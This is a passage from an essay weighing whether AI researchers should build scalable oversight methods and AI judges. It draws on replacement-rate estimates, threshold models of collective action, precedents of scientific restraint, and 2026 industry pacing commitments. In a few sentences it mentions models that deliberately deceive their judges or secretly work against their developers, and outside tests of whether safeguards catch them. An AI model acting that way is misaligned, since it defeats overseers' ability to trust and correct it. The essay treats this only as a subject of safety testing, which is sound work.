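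Neither resemblance establishes descent. People at the same company can easily borrow from one another, but a company that wants to train on tasks without answer keys needs some kind of judge, and an AI model is the obvious candidate. The stated ambitions around the Olympiad result were about capability. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with team members Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, opens with the hope that much longer reasoning will solve great open problems in mathematics and science. (Alex Wei is not the Wei whose examples of easy checking appeared earlier.)

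OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want better judges. The Information, citing two people involved, reported that most of a promising reasoning model's published gains vanished when the company turned it into o3, a version for chat. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo described an expert who used to find three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but found this harder with GPT-5. That is one person's experience, and someone who can't think of a question a model will get wrong may still be able to mark its answers. But a company that pays experts to find a model's weaknesses will probably also pay for an AI that finds more of them.

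### The replacement rate in 2018, 2023 and 2026

These histories suggest that the replacement rate has risen a lot since 2018. Over the five-year period used in the previous section, each year of lead lowers the rate by 0.2.

In 2018, safety researchers may have been years ahead of others on RLHF. If others would have needed two or three more years, the rate for the group was between 0.4 and 0.6. Christiano would probably put the rate higher, since he thinks companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Developing a training method two years early also doesn't necessarily bring powerful AI forward by two years. Until models were good enough to sell as assistants, the lead did little for capability, and it did less for safety than Christiano had hoped.

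By early 2023, ChatGPT had given every developer a reason to copy RLHF, so the rate for basic RLHF was probably close to 1. One commenter said that a paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would be basically a capabilities paper. The rate was still lower for methods of judging harder tasks. Gunjal and colleagues published their rubric method in July 2025, thirty months after Krueger's post. A researcher who had produced something equivalent in January 2023 would have been up to thirty months ahead, which gives a rate of about 0.5. If she had needed a year to develop it, the rate would have been 0.7.

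Those two figures are rough and could be wrong in either direction. Another group might have published earlier if the models of 2023 had been good enough to use as judges, which would raise the rate. Work on rubrics may also have drawn more on earlier oversight research than its stated history suggests, which would lower it. The prediction that "someone else will do it" turned out to be right, but it was weaker as an excuse in 2023, because a lead of a year or two could still have brought a large capability gain forward.

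For a new way of scoring open-ended answers in October 2026, a lead of one or two months seems more realistic, so the rate is about 0.97 or 0.98. A safety researcher who publishes such a method adds very little to capabilities that others would not soon add, and very little to safety if more accurate judging is its only safety benefit. She has a stronger reason to test judges against deliberate deception, because the demand for performance that led to the rubric and proof-checking projects gives companies less reason to run those tests.

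## Tipping points: when one decision changes what others do

A replacement rate of 0.97 reflects who is ready to do a piece of work at one moment. It falls if rival teams lose interest or run out of money, and it rises if they see from a successful product that the work is profitable. A researcher's decision, which the rate is meant to inform, can also change the rate, since refusing may lead others to refuse.

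### How the rate changes

Take again the project with 10 units of safety benefit and 14 of capability harm. If other people would reproduce half of the benefit and 90% of the harm, the researcher's net effect is +3.6. Over a five-year period, 90% means that her rivals are six months behind her. Now suppose that most of them give up, and the one remaining team would need 30 months to catch up. The replacement rate for the harm, r_c, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and her net effect becomes

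(1 − 0.5) × 10 − (1 − 0.5) × 14 = −2.

Her work is the same as before, but it now brings the capability gain forward by 30 months instead of six. The project does more harm than good once r_c drops below about 0.64. So a researcher who checked the excuse carefully last year could be wrong to rely on it now.

The rate for the benefit, r_b, may also change. If the teams that gave up would also have tested the judge against deliberate deception, r_b might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the net effect would be +2. A campaign that persuades only safety-minded researchers to stop could give the few who remain a stronger case for continuing.

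A proper estimate of r_c is based on what would happen after she refuses, including whether others would refuse because she did. People who argue that "someone else will do it" usually assume that nobody would follow her example.

### Ten researchers waiting for one another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) proposed a simple model of how people follow one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also fitted strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they risk more. A junior researcher who needs a reference from the head of her laboratory faces a similar risk.

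Suppose ten researchers could each build an AI judge. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first refusal brings in the second researcher, those two bring in the third, and eventually all ten refuse. If the second researcher instead waits for two refusals, the first still refuses, but one refusal isn't enough for anyone else, so the other nine build the judge.

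| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Average | Number who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |

If any one of the ten could complete the project alone, the first researcher's replacement rate is 0 in the top row, because her refusal leads everyone else to refuse, and 1 in the second row. The only difference between the rows is that one colleague in the second is slightly more reluctant to refuse.

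Let s be the share of the group that has refused so far and F(s) the share whose thresholds are no higher than s. The share refusing at the next stage is F(s), and the process stops when F(s) = s. Granovetter calculated the outcome for a crowd of 100 potential rioters whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread of the curve while keeping the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

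In Granovetter's model, a campaigner can achieve more by slightly lowering one person's threshold than by greatly lowering another's. In the second row of the table, lowering the second researcher's threshold from 2 to 1 would stop the project, while lowering the last researcher's from 9 to 3 would achieve nothing. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised* points out that people commonly assume instead that collective action succeeds once enough of the group want it strongly enough.

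In the second group, one more refusal from any of the nine people building the judge would have led the rest to refuse too. An outsider would have trouble seeing this. They would find nine people at work and one objector, and might conclude that the nine had no qualms. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does.

A failed attempt in one laboratory is also weak evidence of what would happen in the next. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1% of people would riot even if nobody else did, 1% would join once 1% of the crowd was rioting, and so on up to 99%. In a crowd of 100 that matched the city exactly, everyone would riot. But in about half of the crowds of 100 drawn at random from the city, at most one person would, because the crowd lacked someone willing to go first or second.

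Friendships can also affect how many people join in. Suppose a researcher will refuse once half of her 100 colleagues have, and 48 have done so. She knows 20 of the 100 well, 15 of those 20 have refused, and she gives a friend's choice twice the weight of anyone else's. The refusals then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she refuses too. But friendships can also stop a chain early. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd of 100, where everyone would otherwise have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

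### Experiments with committed minorities

Nobody can vary the number of objectors in a real profession while keeping everything else the same, but Centola, Becker and colleagues did something similar in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partner's, but every group soon settled on one name.

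The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up at most 21%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the ordinary players switched.

In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed. That fits the idea that a single person can tip a group, but the two groups had different players, so chance may have played a part.

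Earlier estimates of the tipping point ranged from 10%, in simulations of language, to 40%, in observational work on women in leadership. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. In their model, the tipping point is lower when people take fewer past encounters into account. When they simulated people with a bias towards the old convention, a slightly larger minority could still overturn it.

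The game differs from AI research in a more basic way, because its players had no reason to care which name won and all gained by matching. A researcher who gives up profitable work loses something even if everyone follows her, and a company that keeps building judges after its rivals have stopped may do better than before. The 25% figure is therefore no guide to how many AI researchers would have to refuse.

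How suddenly the change happens may be more relevant. Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24% sees little effect, has no way of knowing how close it is to the tipping point, and often gives up. If refusals in AI research behave the same way, the failure of the first few to change anything is weak evidence that the next few will fail too.

### Small effects and spirals

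A researcher may have to decide what to do without knowing where the threshold is. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, distinguishes two kinds of threshold that people tend to confuse. An absolute threshold is a sharp boundary. In an election, for example, a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A discrimination threshold is the point at which people begin to notice an effect that already existed. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is a real effect even though nobody can feel it.

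Oversight research includes both kinds of case. If a project needs six engineers and has exactly six, one refusal stops it. If a thousand people are working on better judges, one departure might delay the field by a few hours. If enough people leave for the delay to matter, Glover would count those hours as a small share of the harm, just as he counted each bandit's beans.

He also described spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it drops, so even fewer people want to buy it. Small political parties hope for an upward spiral, since each gain in votes makes them look more electable.

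A refusal could start a spiral among scientists. Glover thought that someone who takes a job in weapons research raises the standing of that work among colleagues who respect her. If she turns it down on principle, she lowers its standing slightly, and can criticise the people who do it without looking like a hypocrite. He argued that her refusal makes a difference even if whoever takes the job instead raises its standing just as much. Had she taken it, the other candidates would probably have complained about the shortage of posts and done nothing to discredit the research. He conceded that the effect depends on who refuses, and that few scientists attract as much attention as Bertrand Russell did.

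Nobody knows where spirals start or how fast they move. Glover still thought that people who care about consequences should take a spiral into account whenever one might occur. He also expected some spirals to correct themselves. For example, as more people stop voting, each remaining vote is more likely to matter, and people who understand this will vote again.

### The average effect of a refusal

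In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan proposed a way to estimate the effect of one act without knowing where the threshold lies. He described a butcher who ignores single sales but orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average she causes one more chicken to suffer on a factory farm.

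Kagan imagined a light on the counter that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A customer who saw a green light could buy a chicken knowing that it would make no difference. Without the light, she has to decide based on the chance that her purchase will trigger an order.

Suppose, similarly, that every hundredth refusal leads a company to cancel a project that would do 100 units of harm. A researcher who doesn't know how many people have refused has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the cancellation, so her refusal prevents 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of harm on average. If she gives up less than 1 unit of good by refusing, she should refuse, even though 99 refusals in 100 change nothing.

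### Slack

The philosopher Mark Budolfson argued in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that this reasoning confuses the average effect of many acts with the expected effect of one more. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The 18,001st sale would then cause 5,000 more shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that her purchase will almost certainly not be that sale, so the expected number of extra shirts it causes is close to zero, not one.

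Unsold shirts are slack, a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand before they affect production. Budolfson thinks real supply chains, including those for meat, reliably contain enough slack to make one purchase almost irrelevant. On his account, the size of the group matters less than how far the current situation is from the nearest tipping point.

Job applicants can also provide slack. Suppose a company has 80 suitable applicants for a project that would do 80 units of harm. Each applicant independently has a 10% chance of refusing, so about eight will refuse. Dividing the harm equally would make each applicant responsible for 1 unit, but the expected effect of a refusal depends on how many people the company needs.

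| People needed | Refusals that stop the project | Chance that one applicant's refusal decides it | Harm prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9 | About 15% | About 12 units |
| 50 | 31 | About 3 in 100 billion | Almost none |

Equal shares understate the effect in the first case and greatly overstate it in the second. But the tiny figure in the second row depends on the applicants deciding independently. If thirty of them are waiting to see what a few respected colleagues do, 31 refusals become far more likely. Slack that protects a project well against independent objectors therefore protects it much less when applicants watch one another.

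Budolfson presents slack as a problem for theories that judge acts only by their consequences, not as permission for people to do as they like, because even supporters of those theories think people should cooperate in many such cases. He notes that if meat producers deliberately wasted more animals, so that no purchase could ever matter, buying meat would become acceptable under those theories. An AI company could likewise create slack by recruiting more researchers than it needed, and it would be strange if that made working there less objectionable.

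The philosopher Julia Nefsky questions whether every case has a threshold. There may be no particular refusal that moves a profession from tolerating a kind of work to disapproving of it, so nobody would have a 1 in 100 chance of making it. She later proposed that an act can help to bring about an outcome without determining whether it happens. The act helps as long as the outcome could still fail partly because too few people act that way. On this view, a researcher has a reason to refuse while the norm is still in doubt, but not once it is secure.

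Nefsky therefore rejects a step in the inefficacy argument. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) states the argument as the claim that if one act makes no difference to an outcome, that outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from the act. Nefsky's alternative explains why researchers might have a reason to refuse, but not how strong that reason is compared with the safety benefit they would give up, which someone choosing between two jobs also needs to know.

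Others have defended Kagan's approach for a narrower range of cases. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. The butcher's threshold is periodic because it recurs every 25 sales, so a customer is never far from the next one. An election has a single threshold, which may be very far from the current count. A norm against a kind of research looks more like the election, so Budolfson's objection has more force there than in the butcher's case.

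Even a small chance of starting a norm can outweigh the "someone else will do it" excuse if the norm would stop enough harmful projects. Suppose the researcher whose project has a net effect of +3.6 might start a norm by refusing. If the norm would stop only her own project, which does 4 units of net harm when nobody would replace it, refusing is better only if her chance of starting the norm is above 47%. If it would stop twenty such projects, the chance only has to be above about 4%. Krueger's call for extreme caution makes most sense in the second case. But the researcher would need evidence that her chance is anywhere near 4%, and she can't estimate it by dividing 1 by the number of researchers.

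### What would set the threshold for oversight research

The number of capable teams matters most when any one of them could do the work alone. Suppose each of the other teams has an 80% chance of refusing. With five teams, there is a 41% chance that the other four all refuse and the fifth team's decision determines whether the work happens. With twenty teams, the chance is 1.4%. These figures assume that teams decide independently, and the chance could be higher or lower if they follow each other's lead. Rubric-based scoring has already spread to so many groups that one team's refusal would almost certainly not stop it.

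Only a few companies have the computing power to use a judge to train the most capable models. Many more groups can afford to invent a new kind of judge. The AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalization for Anthropic cost only about $18,000, and such agents also reduce the number of willing people a company needs. A tipping point is therefore more plausible for Krueger's proposal not to train leading models on tasks beyond human judgement than for a refusal to study judges.

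Once a team publishes a method, everyone else can use it, even if some researchers later refuse to work on it. Restraint therefore has to begin before the first good paper, when people are least sure that the method works or that it is dangerous. RLHF was at that stage before 2017, when most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical.

The second effect is that papers are public, while hardly anyone hears about a decision not to write one. In Granovetter's model, people respond to the refusals they know about. If the first of the ten researchers quietly changes topic, the second keeps waiting for someone to refuse, and so do the rest. A researcher who wants her refusal to do more than withdraw her own labour has to tell people about it and explain why.

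Commercial value may be the greatest obstacle, because it counteracts the effect that Granovetter's model depends on, in which each person who acts makes it easier for the next. In a profitable field, each researcher who leaves also makes staying more rewarding, since employers raise pay to fill the gap and rivals face less competition. In the earlier job-market example, where a newcomer added only 0.2 jobs, a departure would remove only 0.2, because new recruits would make up the rest. Refusals will spread only if colleagues' influence is stronger than the financial incentive to stay, and for work on better judges in 2026 that incentive is very strong.

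The "someone else will do it" argument is weaker for work that companies neglect, such as testing whether a judge can withstand deliberate deception. Few people are waiting to take over that work, so the tipping point that matters is the one at which others join. Some researchers may want to see a first result, or have a few colleagues to work with, before they switch to it. Christiano worked on RLHF partly in the hope of drawing others towards the harder problems behind it. Someone who goes first in a neglected field may lead several others to work on it too.

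## Norms among researchers and laboratories

Whether others follow the first person to make a choice depends on how they interpret it, and most never hear her reasons. They infer what people in the field accept from where she works, what she publishes and who hires her students.

### How a choice spreads

Suppose a widely admired safety researcher joins a company to build judges for AI that will run businesses. Her example makes that work more respectable to colleagues, as Glover said of weapons research. Students notice too. If five companies hire people who can train AI critics, students learn to do this, and a few years later dozens more people can take her place. She might excuse her choice by saying that someone else would do the work, but her choice helped increase the number of people who could.

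A respected safety researcher who does this work also gives other people an excuse. A careless company can answer its critics by pointing out that she does the same work. If she publicly refuses to do it, the company can no longer cite her as an example.

But refusing can also make the norm worse. If everyone who worries about deceptive AI stays away from research on judges, people who care mainly about benchmark scores will set the practices that newcomers learn: how to test a judge, which failures to report and whether to keep the judge out of training.

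Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, defends his company on similar grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

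Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice, when it could influence them from second place. He also worries a little about the recruits' messages, since someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

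A careful company can reduce the harm its existing rivals do and still increase total harm if its success draws in other companies. Suppose five companies each do 10 units of harm, 50 in all. A careful company enters and does 8 units, and its example leads each of the others to cut its harm to 8, so the total falls to 48. But if its success also draws in one more company that does 8 units, the total rises to 56.

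### Fission in 1939

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction might sustain itself and make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was likely to run the decisive experiment, and raised the idea of not publishing results.

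Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold results, and physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate, but Joliot's team refused. They had already announced in March that fission releases neutrons, and newspapers had reported some American results. By staying silent, they would also have lost credit for a discovery that several rivals were close to making. In April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Americans stopped holding back their own papers. Within days of the French estimate, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted German officials to the possibility of a weapon.

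A single holdout was enough to defeat Szilard's request, because any team could publish the result alone. He was also asking people to withhold their results while someone else took the credit.

The norm he wanted did take hold a year later. By then Europe was at war, and American journals had begun sending papers on fission to a committee that could delay them. Papers kept their original submission dates, so researchers no longer lost priority by waiting. The first papers on plutonium, submitted in early 1941, appeared in 1946. Joliot's team had also stopped publishing and deposited a sealed account of its work with the French Academy of Sciences.

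When a field suddenly stops publishing, outsiders can infer that it has found something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI researchers who agreed to stop publishing on a promising way of judging outputs would risk alerting outsiders in the same way.

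### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and had the most to gain from using it.

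There is no well-established case of anyone breaking the pause. It lasted about seven months, until roughly 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions matched to the risk. Joshua Lederberg argued there against fixed rules, as did James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. They lost the argument but did not run the forbidden experiments.

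The pause delayed most laboratories by a few months, and the rules that followed set some of them back further. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene and had to take the work to a high-security laboratory in England. The team lost the race to a group working with Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded. That group used synthetic DNA and so faced much lighter restrictions. The institutes relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

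Asilomar, which scientists often cite as proof that a profession can restrain itself, was an unusually easy case. The pause was short and covered a specific list of experiments, and a single funder could punish most American scientists who ignored the rules. Hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA yet. Once companies were competing to make insulin, they looked for work the rules didn't cover.

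### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA are built from molecules that could also exist in mirror image. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making bacteria entirely from mirror-image molecules. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise the ordinary forms. The group asked researchers not to build them and funders not to pay for attempts. One member, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that research.

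Most of the others gave up little by stopping, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and nobody was selling one. They also kept their request narrow, so chemists can go on making single mirror-image molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Scientists disagree about how far research toward a mirror-image bacterium should go. In 2025 they debated whether a limit should already cover a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would be valuable for making drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Some chemists in the field resist a limit that would cover their own work. The wider norm against building a mirror bacterium seems to be holding, though nobody has yet been able to build one.

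An AI critic that finds errors in code is useful now, and it is also a step towards training AI for work that people cannot judge. In this way it resembles a mirror-image ribosome, which would be useful in itself but would also be a step towards mirror-image bacteria. But research on AI judges lacks most of the conditions that helped biologists show restraint. Companies already profit from the research, no single funder controls it, and nobody has written down which experiments researchers should postpone.

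### The commitments of 2026

AI companies have put the "someone else will do it" argument into their own rules. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic followed with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own models. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Now it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

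There is a case for such a condition, since a company that stops alone may lose its position to a less careful one. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could ever have to pause, because only one can be well ahead of the rest, and in a close race none would have to.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't commit signatories to refuse any work.

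Unlike a private refusal, the statement still made signers' views known to one another. John Schulman, whom Christiano had described as the likely inventor of RLHF if others had not got there first, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Without it, a thousand people can each want to slow down while believing they are nearly alone. In the terms of the earlier threshold model, signing reveals people's thresholds without requiring anyone to act first. But because signing requires little sacrifice, it is weak evidence of who would actually stop.

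On 12 September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. By 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR would publish its results.

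OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless the assessors involve the company. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

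Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but judged that they did not meet Altman's promise. He later wrote that Anthropic had not delivered full employee-like access either, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. The promise spread within hours, but the access took two months to arrive and was weaker than promised. Rivals can easily repeat such a promise, but providing the access is harder, and outsiders have trouble checking whether they have done it.

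Government pressure probably helped, which makes it hard to credit Anthropic's example alone. On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. OpenAI connects its programme to that accord in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had also sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's AI systems.

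Slowing down met more resistance. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On the day he hosted the signing of the accord, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Both men could accept outside assessors and still reject a common limit on speed. Zuckerberg's position has some merit, because a company can delay a dangerous model without help from its rivals, but it does not address the competitive pressure against such delays.

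On 30 November Amodei announced steps that will slow Anthropic's own AI development. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, a delay that may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed laws that might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar called instead for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one.

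OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by releasing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic matched OpenAI's disclosure with data, which is better evidence of a spreading norm than a matching promise. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the employees' statement in July.

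Individuals were speaking up too. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, describes a "preference cascade" in October, in which people reveal doubts once they see others doing so. His examples include a resignation from the industry and a day of public testimony in New York. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the world should probably slow down now. In 2023 he had expected that much of any delay from avoiding RLHF would be made up later. He is a pioneer of RLHF and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so his call to slow down makes it less risky for junior researchers to say the same.

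But it is easier to agree that somebody should slow down than to agree on how. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls the consensus fragile and writes that no one knows what pacing means in practice. If everyone can define the norm for themselves, few violations will be caught.

### Whether these norms cover oversight research

All these commitments concern how fast companies train models, how they test them, or when they release and use them. None discourages scalable oversight research, and some would reward it.

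The clearest case is Pachocki's proposal, under which a company would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Progress in oversight would then allow the company to build the next, stronger model. This should please people who want strong AI as soon as it is safe, but it gives anyone who shares Krueger's view that AI should not go beyond what people can judge a reason to worry, because a convincing AI judge would help a company get past the limit.

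A limit on pretraining loss would also miss much of the capability gained from better judges. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at proofs by training it on a better checker's scores, roughly as DeepSeek did. If other measures didn't cover that stage, the limit would give companies an extra incentive to develop judges.

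Proposals to limit computing power come closest to dealing with oversight research, because they have to define capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Independent auditors would check each company's figures so that rivals could trust that it was keeping to the cap. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The debate training that raised mathematical accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment would therefore count toward the 15%.

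Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, since companies will relabel work to avoid a cap. But they would exempt "narrow safety activities" and treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. Anthropic's $18,000 experiment on weak-to-strong generalization would probably be too small for them to want to police. They do not claim to measure whether a given project improves capabilities.

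The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would instead have companies shift resources if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The resources would move from the risky activities to wider use of existing AI or to research that makes automation safer. Work on judges could plausibly count as that kind of research. The same debate experiment might therefore compete for a small allowance under Larsen and Dean's rule but receive extra money under IFP's.

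These accounting rules don't settle whether a conscientious researcher should take the job, but they could change the effect of her refusal. Under a fixed cap, a company that wants to train a judge has to give up some other capabilities work, so the capability gain from the judge partly replaces another gain. Without a cap, the judge is more likely to increase the total gain.

The arrival of outside assessors also affects how easily safety researchers can be replaced. Apollo Research is to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect models that secretly work against their developers. Companies previously had little commercial demand for this kind of test. If more of them commission it, a researcher who specialises in such tests will become somewhat easier to replace, which is welcome because the work will depend less on that person.

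### Whether AI is inevitable

Many uses of the "someone else will do it" argument rest on a larger belief that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. Krueger rejects that belief in his November 2025 essay "AI is not inevitable", and the nonprofit he founded is called Evitable. His position fits his warning about tipping points. If enough people's willingness to build AI depends on what they expect others to do, the outcome isn't fixed before they choose.

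In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable, and that the technology then develops toward those uses. He also distrusts companies that offer to regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning.

Belief in a race can help cause one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how each country treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more, which then seems to confirm the threat. They add that the race gives laboratories that neglect safety a convenient excuse. Similarly, a researcher who tells her colleagues that the work is bound to happen makes it slightly more likely.

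The people who would supposedly do the work anyway may also depend on the leaders' discoveries. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. This showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders' discoveries. Over the five-year period used earlier, the longer lag would lower their replacement rate from about 0.89 to 0.78. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue for the same reason that a slowdown in America alone would also slow China.

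Going first is still hard. Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers each week to those that don't, so companies may keep going even if they all want to slow down. They may be able to coordinate and still not do it. Szilard's effort in 1939 failed even though nearly everyone he approached was willing to cooperate.

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, because many groups can build powerful AI and authoritarian states must not get there first, and also undesirable, because AI offers great benefits and people can build it safely. The second claim matters more, since it would apply even if every country agreed to stop. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without much argument, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Either answer would separate his prediction about what other people will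 do from his judgement about what they ought to do.

China's suspicion is another obstacle. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". The ChinaTalk estimate also describes only a delay, since a company that is 13 months behind will still get to the same point unless people use the time to reach an agreement.

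Arbel and Tokson's counterexamples suggest that control over a technology could last where success depends on factories, money and skills that people learn on the job. This is why countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Training the largest models requires many of these chips, so governments have something physical to regulate, which they don't have with a new method for judging answers.

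The "someone else will do it" excuse is weakest for the first researcher to publish a scalable oversight method. She may say that laboratories abroad would have built it anyway, but if they built it four months later by following her paper, her work helped them do it.
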